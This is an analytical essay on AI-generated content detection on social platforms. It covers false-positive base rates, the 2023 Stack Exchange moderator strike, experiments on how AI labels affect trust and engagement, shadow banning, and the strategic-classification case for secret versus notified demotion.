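Some people are very good at recognising AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired people to read 300 non-fiction articles, decide whether AI had written each one and explain why. The majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing was wrong on only one article. The five beat most of the detectors tested, even when the AI text had been through a tool meant to disguise it.

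An ordinary reader's suspicion may still be unreliable. Al Ali and colleagues cite studies in which people found it difficult to tell human and AI text apart. Someone who presses LinkedIn's "Seems like AI slop" button has no colleagues to outvote a bad guess and doesn't have to give a reason. The five readers in the experiment judged whole articles, so their success may not carry over to short comments.

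A platform could not afford five experienced readers for every post, but it could use them for appeals.

### What the error rates mean for a million posts

How many of a platform's flags are wrong depends on both the false positive rate and the base rate, the share of posts that are AI-generated:

share of flags that are wrong = (human posts × false positive rate) ÷ (all flagged posts)

On one generous reading of LinkedIn's 94% claim, a detector catches 94% of AI posts and wrongly flags 6% of human ones. The table shows what would happen if a platform ran such a detector on a million posts, with that false positive rate and with a rate of 0.5%.

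| AI share of posts | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6% | 376,000 | 36,000 | 9% |
| 5% | 6% | 47,000 | 57,000 | 55% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 47,000 | 4,750 | 9% |

The first two rows describe the same detector. About one flag in eleven is wrong where AI posts are common, but most flags are wrong where AI posts are rare, because human posts far outnumber them. A company could test its detector on a stream full of AI spam, find that 91% of its flags were correct, and then get much worse results in a gardening group with few AI posts.

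The same share of flags is wrong in the first and last rows, but the first row has more than seven times as many wrongly flagged human posts. Marta's human-written post has a 6% chance of being wrongly flagged in each of the first two rows, however much AI content other people post.

### One author with 100 posts

A small risk per post adds up for someone who posts often. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of human-written posts and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags none of an author's 100 human-written posts is 0.995 to the power of 100, or about 61%. The author therefore has about a 39% chance of at least one false flag. At a false positive rate of 6%, at least one false flag is almost certain.

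A detector's errors probably cluster by author, because an author's posts tend to share a style. Suppose a detector wrongly flags half the posts of one author in a hundred and no one else's. If everyone posts equally often, its false positive rate is only 0.5%, but each affected author can expect about 50 false flags in 100 posts. If the platform also penalises accounts for repeated violations, those authors will bear nearly all of the wrongful penalties.

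Liang and colleagues' results show this kind of clustering across detectors. If seven detectors each flagged 61% of the 91 essays independently, all seven would flag the same essay in only about three cases. All seven flagged 18 of the essays, so some essays evidently had features that misled every detector. The Pinterest artist who had to appeal against repeated false labels may have had the same problem with images.

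Autistic writers may also be at risk of having their work wrongly flagged. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors mistake autistic writing styles for AI. Anecdotes can't establish how often this happens, but a platform's average false-positive rate would hardly change even if its detector consistently misjudged a small group.

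Tests with few authors can miss a small group of writers whose work a detector always flags. If one writer in a hundred were in this group, a random sample of 99 writers would have about a 37% chance of including none of them. Epoch AI acknowledges that its 495 passages are not fully independent because each of its 99 writers supplied five.

### The Stack Exchange dispute

In 2023 volunteer moderators at Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, went on strike in a dispute over false positives. They had been suspending users they suspected of posting answers from ChatGPT. On 29 May the company privately told them to stop suspending people for AI-generated content and to stop using detectors as evidence. It posted a shortened version of the policy publicly the next day.

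Stack Exchange (2023) gave its reasons in the full text, published in July. It had run detectors on posts from before ChatGPT's release, and they flagged 32% (±6 percentage points). Acting only when detectors agreed would have reduced the rate to about 12%, which the company still considered too high. Acting when either of two detectors flagged a post would have raised it to around 50%.

The company concluded from this last figure that half of the posts flagged by either detector could be human, but it confused the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. If the detectors flagged half of all human posts and only 5% of posts were AI-generated, at least 90% of the flags would be wrong. If most posts were AI-generated, a much smaller share of the flags would be wrong.

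Stack Exchange also compared suspensions with participation by country. Pakistan had 3.6 times as many suspensions for using ChatGPT as its participation would imply, India 1.75 times, and the United States 0.6 times. The company blamed detectors' bias against non-native English speakers. A commenter replied that people in some countries might use ChatGPT more. The company did not release the raw data, so outsiders could not test either explanation.

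Under the new policy, moderators could accept only a freely given admission as evidence of AI use, although text obviously pasted from ChatGPT counted as an admission. This protected innocent users, but also anyone who posted AI answers without admitting it. Moderators could still suspend people for repeatedly posting poor answers, whether or not AI had written them.

Stack Overflow moderators went on strike in June 2023. In an open letter quoted by Gizmodo, they accused the company of "a near-total prohibition on moderating AI-generated content". Philippe Beaudette, the company's vice-president of community, told IT Brew that 22% of moderators were taking part (*Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow*, 2023). He also said that the use of detectors had coincided with a dramatic rise in suspensions of people who had posted little or nothing before.

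That rise is ambiguous, since both genuine newcomers and people who sign up to post ChatGPT's answers have short records. The 32% figure also applies to detectors, not moderators' decisions, and a moderator who considered other evidence might have made fewer mistakes. One commenter thought the policy came close to accusing moderators of blindly applying the detectors' results.

The argument was harder to settle because the public could not read the full policy that moderators were protesting against. Stack Exchange later published the text, saying that the difference between the public and private versions had caused confusion. By then it had replaced the policy with an interim one.

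### Mistakes that nobody reports

Stack Exchange had years of posts from before ChatGPT, so it could estimate, without hearing from users, how often its detectors flagged human work. Any platform with an old enough archive can do the same, even if it demotes posts secretly. But old posts become a poorer guide as people write about new subjects and in new ways, and for a new post, often only the author knows whether AI wrote it.

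If a platform tells authors when it flags their posts as AI-generated and lets them appeal, some will send in drafts or other evidence. Each successful appeal gives the platform a recent human text that its detector misjudged. According to Epoch AI, Pangram credits its low false positive rate to repeated "hard-negative mining", which means finding human texts that the detector mistakes for AI and training it on them. A platform that secretly demotes posts loses this source of training data.

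The case above has 57,000 wrong flags and 47,000 correct ones. If 10% of the wrongly flagged authors and 2% of the correctly flagged ones appeal, the platform receives 6,640 appeals, of which 5,700 are justified. If it judges them all correctly, 86% of appeals will succeed. This overstates the share of wrong flags, which is 55%, because wrongly flagged authors are more likely to appeal. Even so, 5,700 proven mistakes would make it hard to conclude that the detector was working well.

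If the platform demotes posts secretly, it gets no such warning, and its other data may seem to confirm its mistakes. Demoted posts get fewer likes and replies because fewer people see them, and a platform that doesn't allow for this could take the poor response as evidence of poor quality. If it trains its classifier on that response, the classifier may flag the same authors with more confidence.

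The platform could also misjudge how much AI content it has. In this example it flags 104,000 posts, or 10.4% of the total, although only 5% are AI-generated. It could correct the estimate if it knew that its detector flags 6% of human posts. Without that figure, it might take its false positives as evidence of a growing AI problem and lower the cut-off, which would flag even more human posts.

Staff could review a random sample of secret demotions, but asking the authors for drafts would reveal the demotions. The platform could also pay people to write new posts under supervision and run the detector on them. That would give a fair estimate of the average error rate, but a panel of 100 writers might easily include nobody whose style the detector always mistakes for AI. An author with such a style could identify herself by appealing, but only if she knew the platform had flagged her.

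## Experiments and surveys on trust in labels and in hidden demotion

Researchers have run dozens of experiments on how readers respond to posts labelled as AI-generated. Most found that readers believe the post a little less, engage with it less and trust its author less. Researchers know much less about authors whose posts a platform secretly demotes, partly because those authors can't report a demotion they don't know about.

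### Human headlines with a false AI label

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on false labels. In its first experiment, 1,976 Americans each saw 16 headlines laid out like Facebook posts. Half the headlines were true and half were false. People had written half of them, and ChatGPT had written the rest from the same kinds of articles. Some participants rated each headline's accuracy from 1 to 6, and the others rated how likely they were to share it.

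For one group, the researchers put the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" on some of the human-written headlines. The false label lowered ratings by 0.12 to 0.20 points, depending on which unlabelled headlines served as the comparison. Correctly labelling ChatGPT's headlines lowered their ratings by about the same amount, 0.17 points. Participants evidently reacted to the label, because without one they rated ChatGPT's headlines as slightly more accurate than the human originals.

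These effects are small. A "False" label lowered ratings by 0.56 points, about three times as much as the "AI-generated" label, so participants did not treat "AI-generated" as another way of saying "untrue". An average fall of 0.2 points could mean that every reader became slightly more doubtful, or that one reader in ten lowered their rating by two points and the rest did not change theirs. If Marta, the beekeeper, sells honey to 50 regular customers, that is the difference between all of them becoming slightly more doubtful and five of them becoming much more doubtful.

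Most such experiments recruit volunteers from online panels, who may not resemble the public. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) avoided this problem by using a probability sample of British adults, half of whom saw an article with an AI label. That half also rated the article as less accurate, though the label had few wider effects.

A reader can doubt a text and still be persuaded by it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The message changed people's views about equally in all three groups. Labels may therefore do little to make AI propaganda less persuasive,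 though this is one of the main things people hope they will do.

### Whether unlabelled posts gain from labels elsewhere

If a platform labels some AI images, readers may assume that unlabelled pictures are real. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) tested this on 877 German Instagram users. Each saw 12 mock Instagram posts, six with real news photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered pictures. Two of the three groups saw labels on three of the six AI pictures. Participants then judged whether the event in each picture had happened.

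On a scale from 0 to 1, labelling an AI picture lowered its perceived authenticity by about 0.09, or 0.27 standard deviations. Unlabelled pictures scored 0.019 higher if the participant had seen labels on other pictures. Most of this increase seems to have come from real photographs, which rose by 0.024. Unlabelled AI pictures rose by 0.011, which could be due to chance.

If the 0.011 increase in belief in unlabelled fakes is real, it would cancel out the benefit of labelling once a platform missed roughly eight fakes for every one it labelled. This ratio is a rough guide at best, because the experiment was too small to measure the increase well, but platforms do miss many fakes.

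Altay and Gilardi looked for the same effect among headlines and found none. Pictures may differ from headlines, or the effect may be too small to detect reliably. According to research cited in *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), labels can reduce belief in true claims made with AI content and increase belief in misleading AI content that has no label. Readers seem to judge whether a post's claim is true by a label that only describes how the post was made.

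The Debrief reported on an experiment in the Journal of Science Communication in which an AI label made misinformation in science posts more credible and correct information less so. This conflicts with Altay and Gilardi's finding that labels lowered ratings of true and false headlines by similar amounts.

### What the wording changes

The label "AI-generated" is vague, and readers tend to assume that AI did all the work. In a second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi told some participants what the label meant. One group learned that a journalist had written the article and AI had only improved its style. Another learned that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources, and a third that AI had chosen the topic and written everything.

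The label lowered ratings only in the last of these groups and in a group that got no definition. People who see a bare "AI-generated" label therefore seem to imagine a machine working without supervision. A more specific label could spare someone who used AI only to correct punctuation from these lower ratings, but the platform would need to know how she had used it, which it can't learn from a detector that returns a single score.

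More detail can also reduce trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), readers trusted news articles less after a detailed disclosure of AI use but not after a one-line notice. Both versions made readers more likely to check sources. About two-thirds of participants still preferred the detailed version, so people's stated preferences about labels are a poor guide to how they will react to them. The two experiments don't necessarily conflict, because Altay and Gilardi's definitions reassured readers when they described a small role for AI, while a long list of AI's contributions may remind readers how large its role was.

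Platforms can also choose whether a label describes how a picture was made or warns that it may deceive. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that "AI-generated" and "Misleading" labels lowered belief by the same amount. However, the text beneath the "Misleading" label also said that the post contained AI-generated media, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the word "Misleading". Pawelczyk and colleagues cite an American study by Wittenberg and others in which the stronger word "Manipulated" reduced belief by 0.27 standard deviations, compared with 0.14 for "AI-generated".

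A harsher word on the label would be useful for a fake photograph of a politician, but on Marta's picture of a honey jar it would suggest that she was dishonest, not just that she used AI. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) notes that one earlier comparison of label wordings used only misleading AI images, so it could not show how the labels affected harmless posts.

### Trust in the person who used AI

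The headlines in these experiments had no visible author, so the experiments can't show how a label affects an author's reputation. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) studied that directly in 13 experiments, in which people judged professors, job applicants, designers, investment funds and others, some of whom disclosed using AI. Those who disclosed it were always trusted less.

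*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes experiments with more than 5,000 participants in total. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less if its advertisement disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer who disclosed it 20% less.

Trust fell even when the person said that AI had only proofread the work, or that a human had reviewed the result. Altay and Gilardi asked a different question, which may explain why their readers did not penalize AI polishing. A reader can trust an article's facts because a journalist wrote it, and still think less of the journalist for getting help from AI.

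In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann (2026) ran a further experiment to find out why disclosing AI use lowers trust. Participants who learned that someone had used AI saw the work as less typical of how the job is done. This made the person seem less committed to the job and less authentic, so participants trusted the person less. AI use may also count against fiction and poetry. *The authenticity penalty* summarises 16 experiments with more than 27,000 participants, who rated creative writing lower if they believed that AI had been involved, even when a person had worked on it too.

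Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when someone else revealed a person's AI use than when the person admitted it. This is the worst result for a wrongly labelled author. Ober gives an AI detector as an example of how such exposure could happen, and a platform's automatic label is similar. Readers who see one on Marta's post may conclude that she used AI without mentioning it, and think her both lazy and evasive.

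In *The disclosure dilemma* (Long, 2025), 1,500 people read a public health message. Those told at the start that AI had generated it found it less credible and retained 17% less of it, but their view of the institution behind it did not worsen. Those who learned about the AI afterwards trusted the institution much less.

Unlike the people in these experiments, Marta is innocent and can deny the charge. Readers might not believe her, though, because they would expect the same denial from someone who had used AI and wanted to hide it.

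### Likes and shares

People may act differently in a feed than they say they would in an experiment. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026) therefore studied engagement on TikTok after it introduced its disclosure policy, and also ran eight experiments. Content with a disclosure got less engagement in both the field data and the experiments. The newsletter Science Says reports in *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement* that, across the study's 1,135,817 TikTok posts from 8,650 accounts, those with a disclosure got 7% to 8% fewer likes. TikTok did not assign the disclosures at random, so the field data alone can't prove that they caused the difference, but the experiments support that explanation.

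The researchers ruled out worse quality and a general dislike of AI as explanations. People felt less connected to a creator who used AI, partly because they thought the creator had made less effort. The loss disappeared when the AI tool sounded difficult to use. This fits Schilke and Reimann's finding about commitment. It also means a false label takes away credit for work the author did herself.

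A Danish study found much larger effects. Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer of Copenhagen Business School showed almost 700 people identical posts labelled as human-made, AI-enhanced or AI-generated, as Sørensen (2026), in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, reports. The fall in emotional engagement depended on the kind of post:

| Label | Emotional post | Factual post |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enhanced | −24 percentage points | −13 percentage points |
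| AI-generated | −46 percentage points | −27 percentage points |

These figures measure how people felt about a post, whereas TikTok's figures measure how often people pressed a button. The participants also noticed the labels, but Wessel says many platforms design theirs to be easy to miss. A platform that made its labels prominent might therefore see engagement fall by much more than 7%, including for authors it labelled by mistake.

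A label would probably do less damage to Marta's guide to wintering hives than to her post about losing a colony she had kept for nine years. An "AI-enhanced" label would also do less damage if readers saw it only after reading the post. In the Danish study, this delay helped by about 13 points, but it made no difference to posts labelled "AI-generated".

Not every study finds a loss. Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI* describes a study in which disclosure increased engagement with short videos but lowered opinions of their quality. Curiosity about what AI can do might explain the increase, in which case it may fade as AI videos become ordinary. The extra engagement would be little comfort to someone whose own footage was wrongly labelled as AI-generated.

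### Suspicion where no label exists

Readers still suspect some authors of using AI when books carry no label. Amazon asks authors who use its self-publishing service to disclose AI-generated content but doesn't show buyers the answer. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. An AI model scored each review for suspicion of AI authorship and flagged 38 (4.4%), but a closer reading showed that two of these made no such claim.

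The rate was 35% for books about generative AI, where readers may have good reason to be suspicious because many of the books are self-published. The next highest rate was 5.7%, for gardening books. Some gardening reviewers had concrete evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist or pictures that AI had apparently drawn, while others had only a feeling about the prose.

Two reviewers accused books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, of being AI-generated. Of the 36 real accusations, seven offered no evidence, and the most common grounds were prose style and lack of depth. One reviewer called a security guide "either AI slop, poorly edited, or English is not the writer's first language", treating three very different explanations as interchangeable. Some AI detectors have also wrongly flagged writers whose first language is not English.

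Readers' explanations for shallow content also depended on the book's subject. Among reviews that complained strongly of it, 13% also blamed AI if the book was about AI, compared with 4.4% for non-technical books. At least some reviewers now use "AI-generated" as a general insult for bland writing. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) similarly found that people shown art without labels tended to credit the pictures they liked to humans, whatever their real source.

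Shen, Bhatta and colleagues (2025) read 254 comments on Sora, OpenAI's video app, for *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms*. They found that some users suspected other commenters were bots because their replies sounded alike.

On Amazon, the accusations did not seem to hurt sales rank. Accused books had a median rank of 5.5 on their bestseller lists, compared with 7.0 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But the sample contained only bestsellers, so it excluded any book that had dropped off the lists because of suspicion.

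Dibia proposes that a platform act on such complaints only if several readers of the same book independently cite concrete evidence. This rule would have picked out four of the 78 books and ignored isolated complaints. LinkedIn's button doesn't ask for a reason, so it doesn't collect the information needed to make this distinction.

### Authors who believe a platform has hidden them

Research on hidden demotion has had to start with users who suspect it has happened to them. *Shedding Light on Shadowbanning*, by Gabriel Nicholas, reports a 2022 survey for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit. Nearly one in ten US social media users in the survey believed that a platform had shadow banned them.

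The figure counts people who believe they have been shadow banned, and it could be wrong in both directions. It includes people whose posts were simply unpopular, and it leaves out anyone whose reach a platform cut without their noticing. A fall in the figure could therefore mean that platforms were demoting less or that they were hiding it better.

When platforms deny hiding posts, authors find it harder to trust their own observations. In *"Shadowbanning Is Not a Thing"*, Kelley Cotter studied Instagram influencers who believed that the platform was hiding their posts while it denied shadow banning. She calls it "black box gaslighting" when a platform uses its presumed knowledge of its own algorithm to make users doubt what they have seen. An influencer might notice that her posts had vanished from a hashtag, read that shadow banning does not exist, and conclude that her work had got worse.

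Even if the influencers were wrong about the cause, they could still have a reasonable complaint, because only the platform could check the cause. Danny Mekić had to sue X to have it checked in his case.

### Whether explanations change what people post

The largest study of whether telling authors about moderation has benefits beyond fairness concerns removal rather than demotion. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert analysed 32 million Reddit posts. Users who received an explanation when moderators removed a post were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from human moderators, so a platform need not hire people to write them.

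The study was observational. Reddit's moderators chose when to explain, and may have done so more often for users who seemed willing to learn. But the study's result agrees with that of the Facebook study of removed and filtered comments described earlier.

It is uncertain how far this applies to suspected AI use. Someone who broke a rule by accident can use the explanation to follow it next time. Marta broke no rule, so if a platform explains that her post looked machine-written, she can only appeal or change her style. A spammer who gets the same message can change his style too. If researchers counted only flags, they would therefore see a drop after a notice as success, even though it could mean that people posted less AI content, that they disguised it better, or that human writers like Marta had started adding spelling mistakes to avoid being flagged.

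### The comparison that would settle more

None of the studies described here compares hidden demotion with notified demotion of the same posts that a platform suspects of being AI-generated. The label experiments change what readers know about a post but not how many people it reaches. In the Reddit study, the difference is in what the people who posted know, but their posts had been removed for everyone, not demoted. Neither kind of study can therefore separate the harm of losing an audience from the harm of not being told.

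A platform could compare silent and open demotion by randomly dividing users whose posts it suspects are AI-generated into three groups. It would demote one group's posts silently, demote another's with a notice and a chance to appeal, and leave the third's alone. It would also need to include some users whose posts it knew to be human-written. It could then compare how often people in each group kept posting, how their writing changed and how many spammers returned under new identities.

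Nextdoor's trials of filtering show that a platform can randomise visibility on this scale, but outside researchers mostly can't. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) explains that researchers on a closed platform can post, reply or buy advertisements like any other user, but have little control over how the platform distributes content. They could build a mock social network instead, though a participant who has spent ten minutes on a practice post has much less to lose than Marta.

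Trust would be the hardest thing to measure, because researchers could not ask the silently demoted group about the demotion without revealing it. They could tell the group's members afterwards and record their reactions, which would at least show how trust changes when people find out.

### Reputation or audience

An author loses different things when a platform wrongly labels a post as AI-generated than when it wrongly demotes the post in secret. Suppose Marta has 60 followers, and her post on wintering hives would normally reach 1,000 people and get 100 likes.

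If the platform wrongly labels the post but doesn't change its reach, the TikTok figures suggest she would lose seven or eight likes. That alone might not stop the post spreading. In the simulation described earlier, each reader brings in 1.15 new ones, and a 7% fall in sharing would reduce that to about 1.07. But as many as 1,000 people would see a claim that she had used AI. Those who noticed it might remember it when her next post appeared without a label, as happened to the TikTok cook Nikolai Savic.

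If the platform instead confines the post to her followers, 940 people never see it. They don't think worse of her, because they haven't heard of her. She loses the customers and beekeeping friends she might have made, and she will probably blame her writing. She may stop posting, and the platform would count her as a user who lost interest.

Both harms are hard to undo. A platform can delete a false label, but it does not usually tell the people who saw it that it was wrong. It can lift a demotion, but by then readers have moved on. Platforms have the records to repair some of the damage by showing a correction to everyone who saw the label and giving a post extra distribution after a successful appeal.

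Whether a mistaken demotion or a false label is worse depends on the author. A photojournalist with 200,000 followers would keep most of her audience through a demotion, but she could lose assignments over a false label. A newcomer has little reputation to damage and depends on recommendations to build one. She might well prefer the label, since she could at least reply to it.

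## Arguments for and against keeping demotion secret

A platform can demote a post and still tell its author, so a reason to demote AI content is not necessarily a reason to do it secretly. The best argument for secrecy is that spammers would learn from notices how to avoid demotion. But secrecy hides demotion better from an occasional poster who suspects nothing than from a spammer who can test thousands of posts.

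### Evasion, cost and embarrassment

Nicholas (2022), in *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem*, calls shadow banning a necessary evil in some cases. He gives the example of an extremist who posts every misspelling of a racial slur to see which one gets past the filter. If the platform tells the extremist each time a post is caught, the extremist knows to try another spelling. A spammer could likewise keep rewriting a chatbot-written post until no notice arrives.

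Nicholas would allow secrecy only against people looking for weaknesses in a moderation system. His exception would not cover Marta, who posts her advice without looking for any. He also wants platforms to publish the circumstances in which they use secrecy. He thinks this would do little harm, because anyone skilled enough to warrant secret treatment probably knows that platforms use it. In the Center for Democracy and Technology survey he worked on, 81% of social media users thought shadow banning was sometimes justified.

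Cost is a weaker argument for secrecy. The philosopher Étienne Brown points out on the Blog of the APA that moderators can typically see the history of what a platform has done to a post, so showing it to the author should be affordable. Handling appeals costs more. In the earlier example of a million posts, notices led to 6,640 appeals. At five minutes each, they would take about 550 hours of staff time, which a small platform might struggle to provide. But 5,700 of those appeals were justified, so most of this work comes from the detector's mistakes. If demotion is secret, the wrongly demoted authors bear the consequences of those mistakes instead.

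A quiet demotion also spares an author the embarrassment of a public label, but so does a demotion with a private message.

Platform employees gave Gillespie other reasons in private. Demoting posts is politically safer than removing them, and it lets platforms act against content that staff "know" is bad but can't easily define. This flexibility is useful against AI slop, whose definition keeps changing. But it can also protect rules that platforms would have to drop if they were made public. Nicholas cites leaked TikTok documents, in use until at least late 2019, that instructed moderators to keep people with "ugly facial looks" or "too many wrinkles" out of the For You feed. TikTok says it has retired those standards.

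Secrecy can also be profitable. In *Content Moderation with Shadowbanning*, Hojati and Nault model a platform that is funded by advertising and whose users dislike reading posts much more extreme than their own. In the model, openly removing posts drives extreme users away, while shadow banning keeps them on the platform but hides their posts. The platform then has more users and earns more, provided that users don't strongly suspect shadow banning, so it has no motive to disclose the practice.

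In the basic model, shadow banning can leave society better off than open removal. But if more extreme users are also more suspicious, shadow banning always leaves users and society worse off. Hojati and Nault suggest that policymakers define suitable uses for it, such as against bots and spam, and consider minimum accuracy standards. They compare secret hiding with open removal, so their results don't show that secret demotion is better than demotion with a notice. The profit motive would also apply to Marta, since a platform can show her advertisements whether or not anyone reads her posts.

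### Ranking as an editorial choice

Any ranked feed must place some posts below others, and no author has a right to the top position. A newspaper editor can reject a dull article without giving the writer a chance to contest the decision, and a platform could claim the same freedom over its recommendations.

Gillespie accepts much of this. He thinks that platforms can't avoid curating and that healthy public discussion may require it. But he argues that reducing a post's reach is a form of content moderation, even if a different team does it with different tools, so it raises the same questions as removal about who decides, by what criteria, and which groups bear the burden.

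A platform's freedom to choose which posts to promote doesn't entitle it to mislead the people who write them. When a newspaper rejects an article, the writer can see that it isn't in the paper. But if a platform secretly demotes Marta's post, she still sees it where she put it, and has good reason to think other people can come across it too.

The Forum on Information and Democracy (2025) describes unannounced reductions in visibility as "silent censorship". It cites a standard of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which treats expressing an idea and spreading it as inseparable, so a limit on one is a limit on the other. The court developed this standard for governments, and if it applied to every low ranking, any feed would violate it. The argument is more persuasive for posts that a platform deliberately holds back.

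Brown makes a similar distinction. His definition of hidden moderation includes limiting a post because the platform considers it undesirable, but not ranking it low because few people are likely to enjoy it. The editorial argument is a good defence of ranking Marta's post low for being dull. If the platform limited the post because software classified it as AI-generated, the argument might justify that decision, but not keeping it secret.

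### What authors and the public lose

When a platform secretly demotes a post, its author can't tell whether the post was penalized or readers weren't interested. She might give up a subject she writes about well when she should appeal the demotion instead.

Brown considers an argument by the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh that people subject to an institution's power have a right to an explanation. They need one to follow the rules and to challenge mistakes, and secret demotion prevents both. Some philosophers doubt that this right exists, and Vredenburgh limits it to institutions that people can't reasonably avoid. Brown thinks large platforms plausibly qualify, since it's hard to imagine a politician winning office without them. Marta's case is weaker, because she could post her advice on a beekeeping forum, though she might sell less honey there.

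His main argument is that citizens have a duty to help make institutions fair, and that a platform wrongs them if it hides what they need to know to do so. This argument does not depend on an individual right. Journalists at The Markup, for example, found no evidence that Instagram suppressed pro-Palestinian images of war more often than pro-Israeli ones. Meta's staff could settle the question much more easily with internal data. Outsiders would also struggle to find out whether a platform's AI detector demotes non-native English speakers more often than other people.

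Outsiders can learn something about secret demotion through audits. Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes (2023), in *Silenced on social media*, checked about 25,000 American Twitter accounts for shadow bans several times in 2020 and 2021. The bans were relatively rare, but more likely for bot-like accounts and less likely for verified ones. A reasonable spam filter would produce this pattern, but so would one that often mistakes unverified people for bots.

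Brown concedes the public might not need a notice for every author if platforms published good internal research on bias. He doubts they would, so he favours letting all users see the moderation history of a post or account. This would let people compare how a platform treats similar posts. It would also show Marta's readers that the platform had suspected her of using AI, which would do some of the same damage as a label. A private notice protects her reputation but doesn't let anyone else check for bias, so platforms would still need to publish statistics or give researchers access.

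Even Brown would allow some secrecy. He says, for example, that a platform should not tell a 40-year-old man who keeps sending friend requests to 14-year-olds about the penalties on his account.

### How people respond to a filter

Strategic classification, the mathematical study of filters whose subjects change their behaviour to pass, offers a way to test the evasion argument. In the standard version, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues published in 2016, the designer announces a filter. Each person then works out the easiest change that would get them through, and makes it if passing is worth the effort. A sensible designer expects this and makes the filter stricter.

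Suppose a filter scores authors from 0 to 10 for signs of human effort. Genuine authors naturally score 5 or more, and spammers score less. Anyone can raise their score, but raising it by more than two points takes more effort than passing is worth. If the bar were 5, spammers who score 3 or 4 would improve their posts and pass. The platform should therefore set the bar at 7, which only genuine authors would find worth reaching.

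Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, asked what happens if the designer builds such a filter but keeps it secret. People then have to guess the rule from what happened to others. The researchers define the price of opacity as the difference between two error rates:

price of opacity = error rate when people respond to their guess − error rate when they respond to the real filter

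If the price of opacity is positive, secrecy makes the filter less accurate. Suppose the platform above has 1,000 authors, including 200 genuine ones who score between 5 and 7, and everyone guesses that the secret bar is at 6. Genuine authors below 6 improve only to 6, and those above 6 think they are safe and change nothing, so all 200 fail. The open filter made no errors, so the price of opacity is 20 percentage points. If everyone guesses 8 instead, those between 5 and 6 give up because the bar seems out of reach, and those between 6 and 7 pass.

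Ghalme and colleagues prove that keeping a filter secret can only change a person's result from a pass to a fail. Secrecy therefore shuts out some genuine authors and some spammers, and it makes the filter less accurate if it shuts out more genuine authors than spammers. This is certain if the share of people affected is more than twice the open filter's error rate. The affected spammers would all have passed the open filter, so they already count among its errors and must be fewer than half of the people affected.

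The researchers also simulated how applicants would respond to a secret filter, using 20,222 real loan requests from the lending site Prosper. Secrecy raised the filter's error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few other people's results, and by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. In one simulated case, a woman changed her application because nearly all her contacts had been refused, and the change lost her a loan she would otherwise have got. Similarly, a writer who adds spelling mistakes to seem more human risks a demotion that the original text would have avoided.

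### Why spammers don't fit the model

Secrecy can sometimes make a filter more accurate. Ghalme and colleagues constructed a case with two overlapping groups in which the price of opacity stayed negative however much people learned about the filter. Spam could also make the price negative. The example above assumes that changing a post takes everyone the same effort, but a professional spammer can write one instruction for a chatbot and apply it to thousands of posts.

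Suppose spammers can raise their scores by four points, while genuine authors can still raise theirs by only two. The 1,000 authors include 300 spammers who score between 3 and 5 and the same 200 genuine authors as before. The bar stays at 7.

| What people believe | Genuine authors shut out | Spammers let through | Price of opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows the bar | 0 | 300 | (the open filter) |
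| Everyone guesses 6 | 200 | 0 | −10 points |
| Spammers know the bar and genuine authors guess 6 | 200 | 300 | +20 points |

In the second row, secrecy reduces errors from 300 to 200, but all the remaining errors affect genuine authors. The platform could also stop the spammers by raising the public bar to 9, though that would shut out the same 200 genuine authors. The third row has the most errors and is probably the closest to an established spam business.

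In the model, each person can learn from other people's results and then respond once. Professional spammers can also run their own experiments, using many disposable accounts. Silent demotion makes this harder because it hides the results as well as the rule, but it leaves traces in a post's reach. One post's reach is weak evidence, but an average over 500 posts is about ten times as precise as an average over five. A spammer can therefore publish 500 posts in each of two styles and see which does better, while Marta has too few posts to run that test.

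A notice would still help spammers. If they could control a post's score on a 100-point scale, notices would let them find the cut-off with about seven posts, by halving the range each time. Without notices, they might need hundreds. The extra work is an obstacle for amateurs, and it slows professionals down for a while after the platform changes its filter. This is a reason to withhold notices from accounts that are clearly running such tests, but not from everyone the detector flags.

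### Notice without the detector's workings

A platform can tell an author about a decision without publishing its detector. A notice to Marta could say that software rated her wording as AI-generated, that the platform has therefore stopped recommending the post, and that she can send in her drafts. It would not reveal the cut-off, the training data or the instructions to a language model. X has done nearly the opposite, publishing much of its code without messaging the authors it affects.

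Revealing part of a filter's rule may even make the filter more accurate. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) shows mathematically that partial disclosure can sometimes reduce errors, because it can help people who deserve to pass without telling others enough to get through too. For AI detection, the useful part to reveal would be what evidence of human writing the platform accepts. Marta could then show her document with its week of revisions. A spammer could ask a chatbot to invent drafts, but producing a believable revision history for each of 5,000 posts would be harder.

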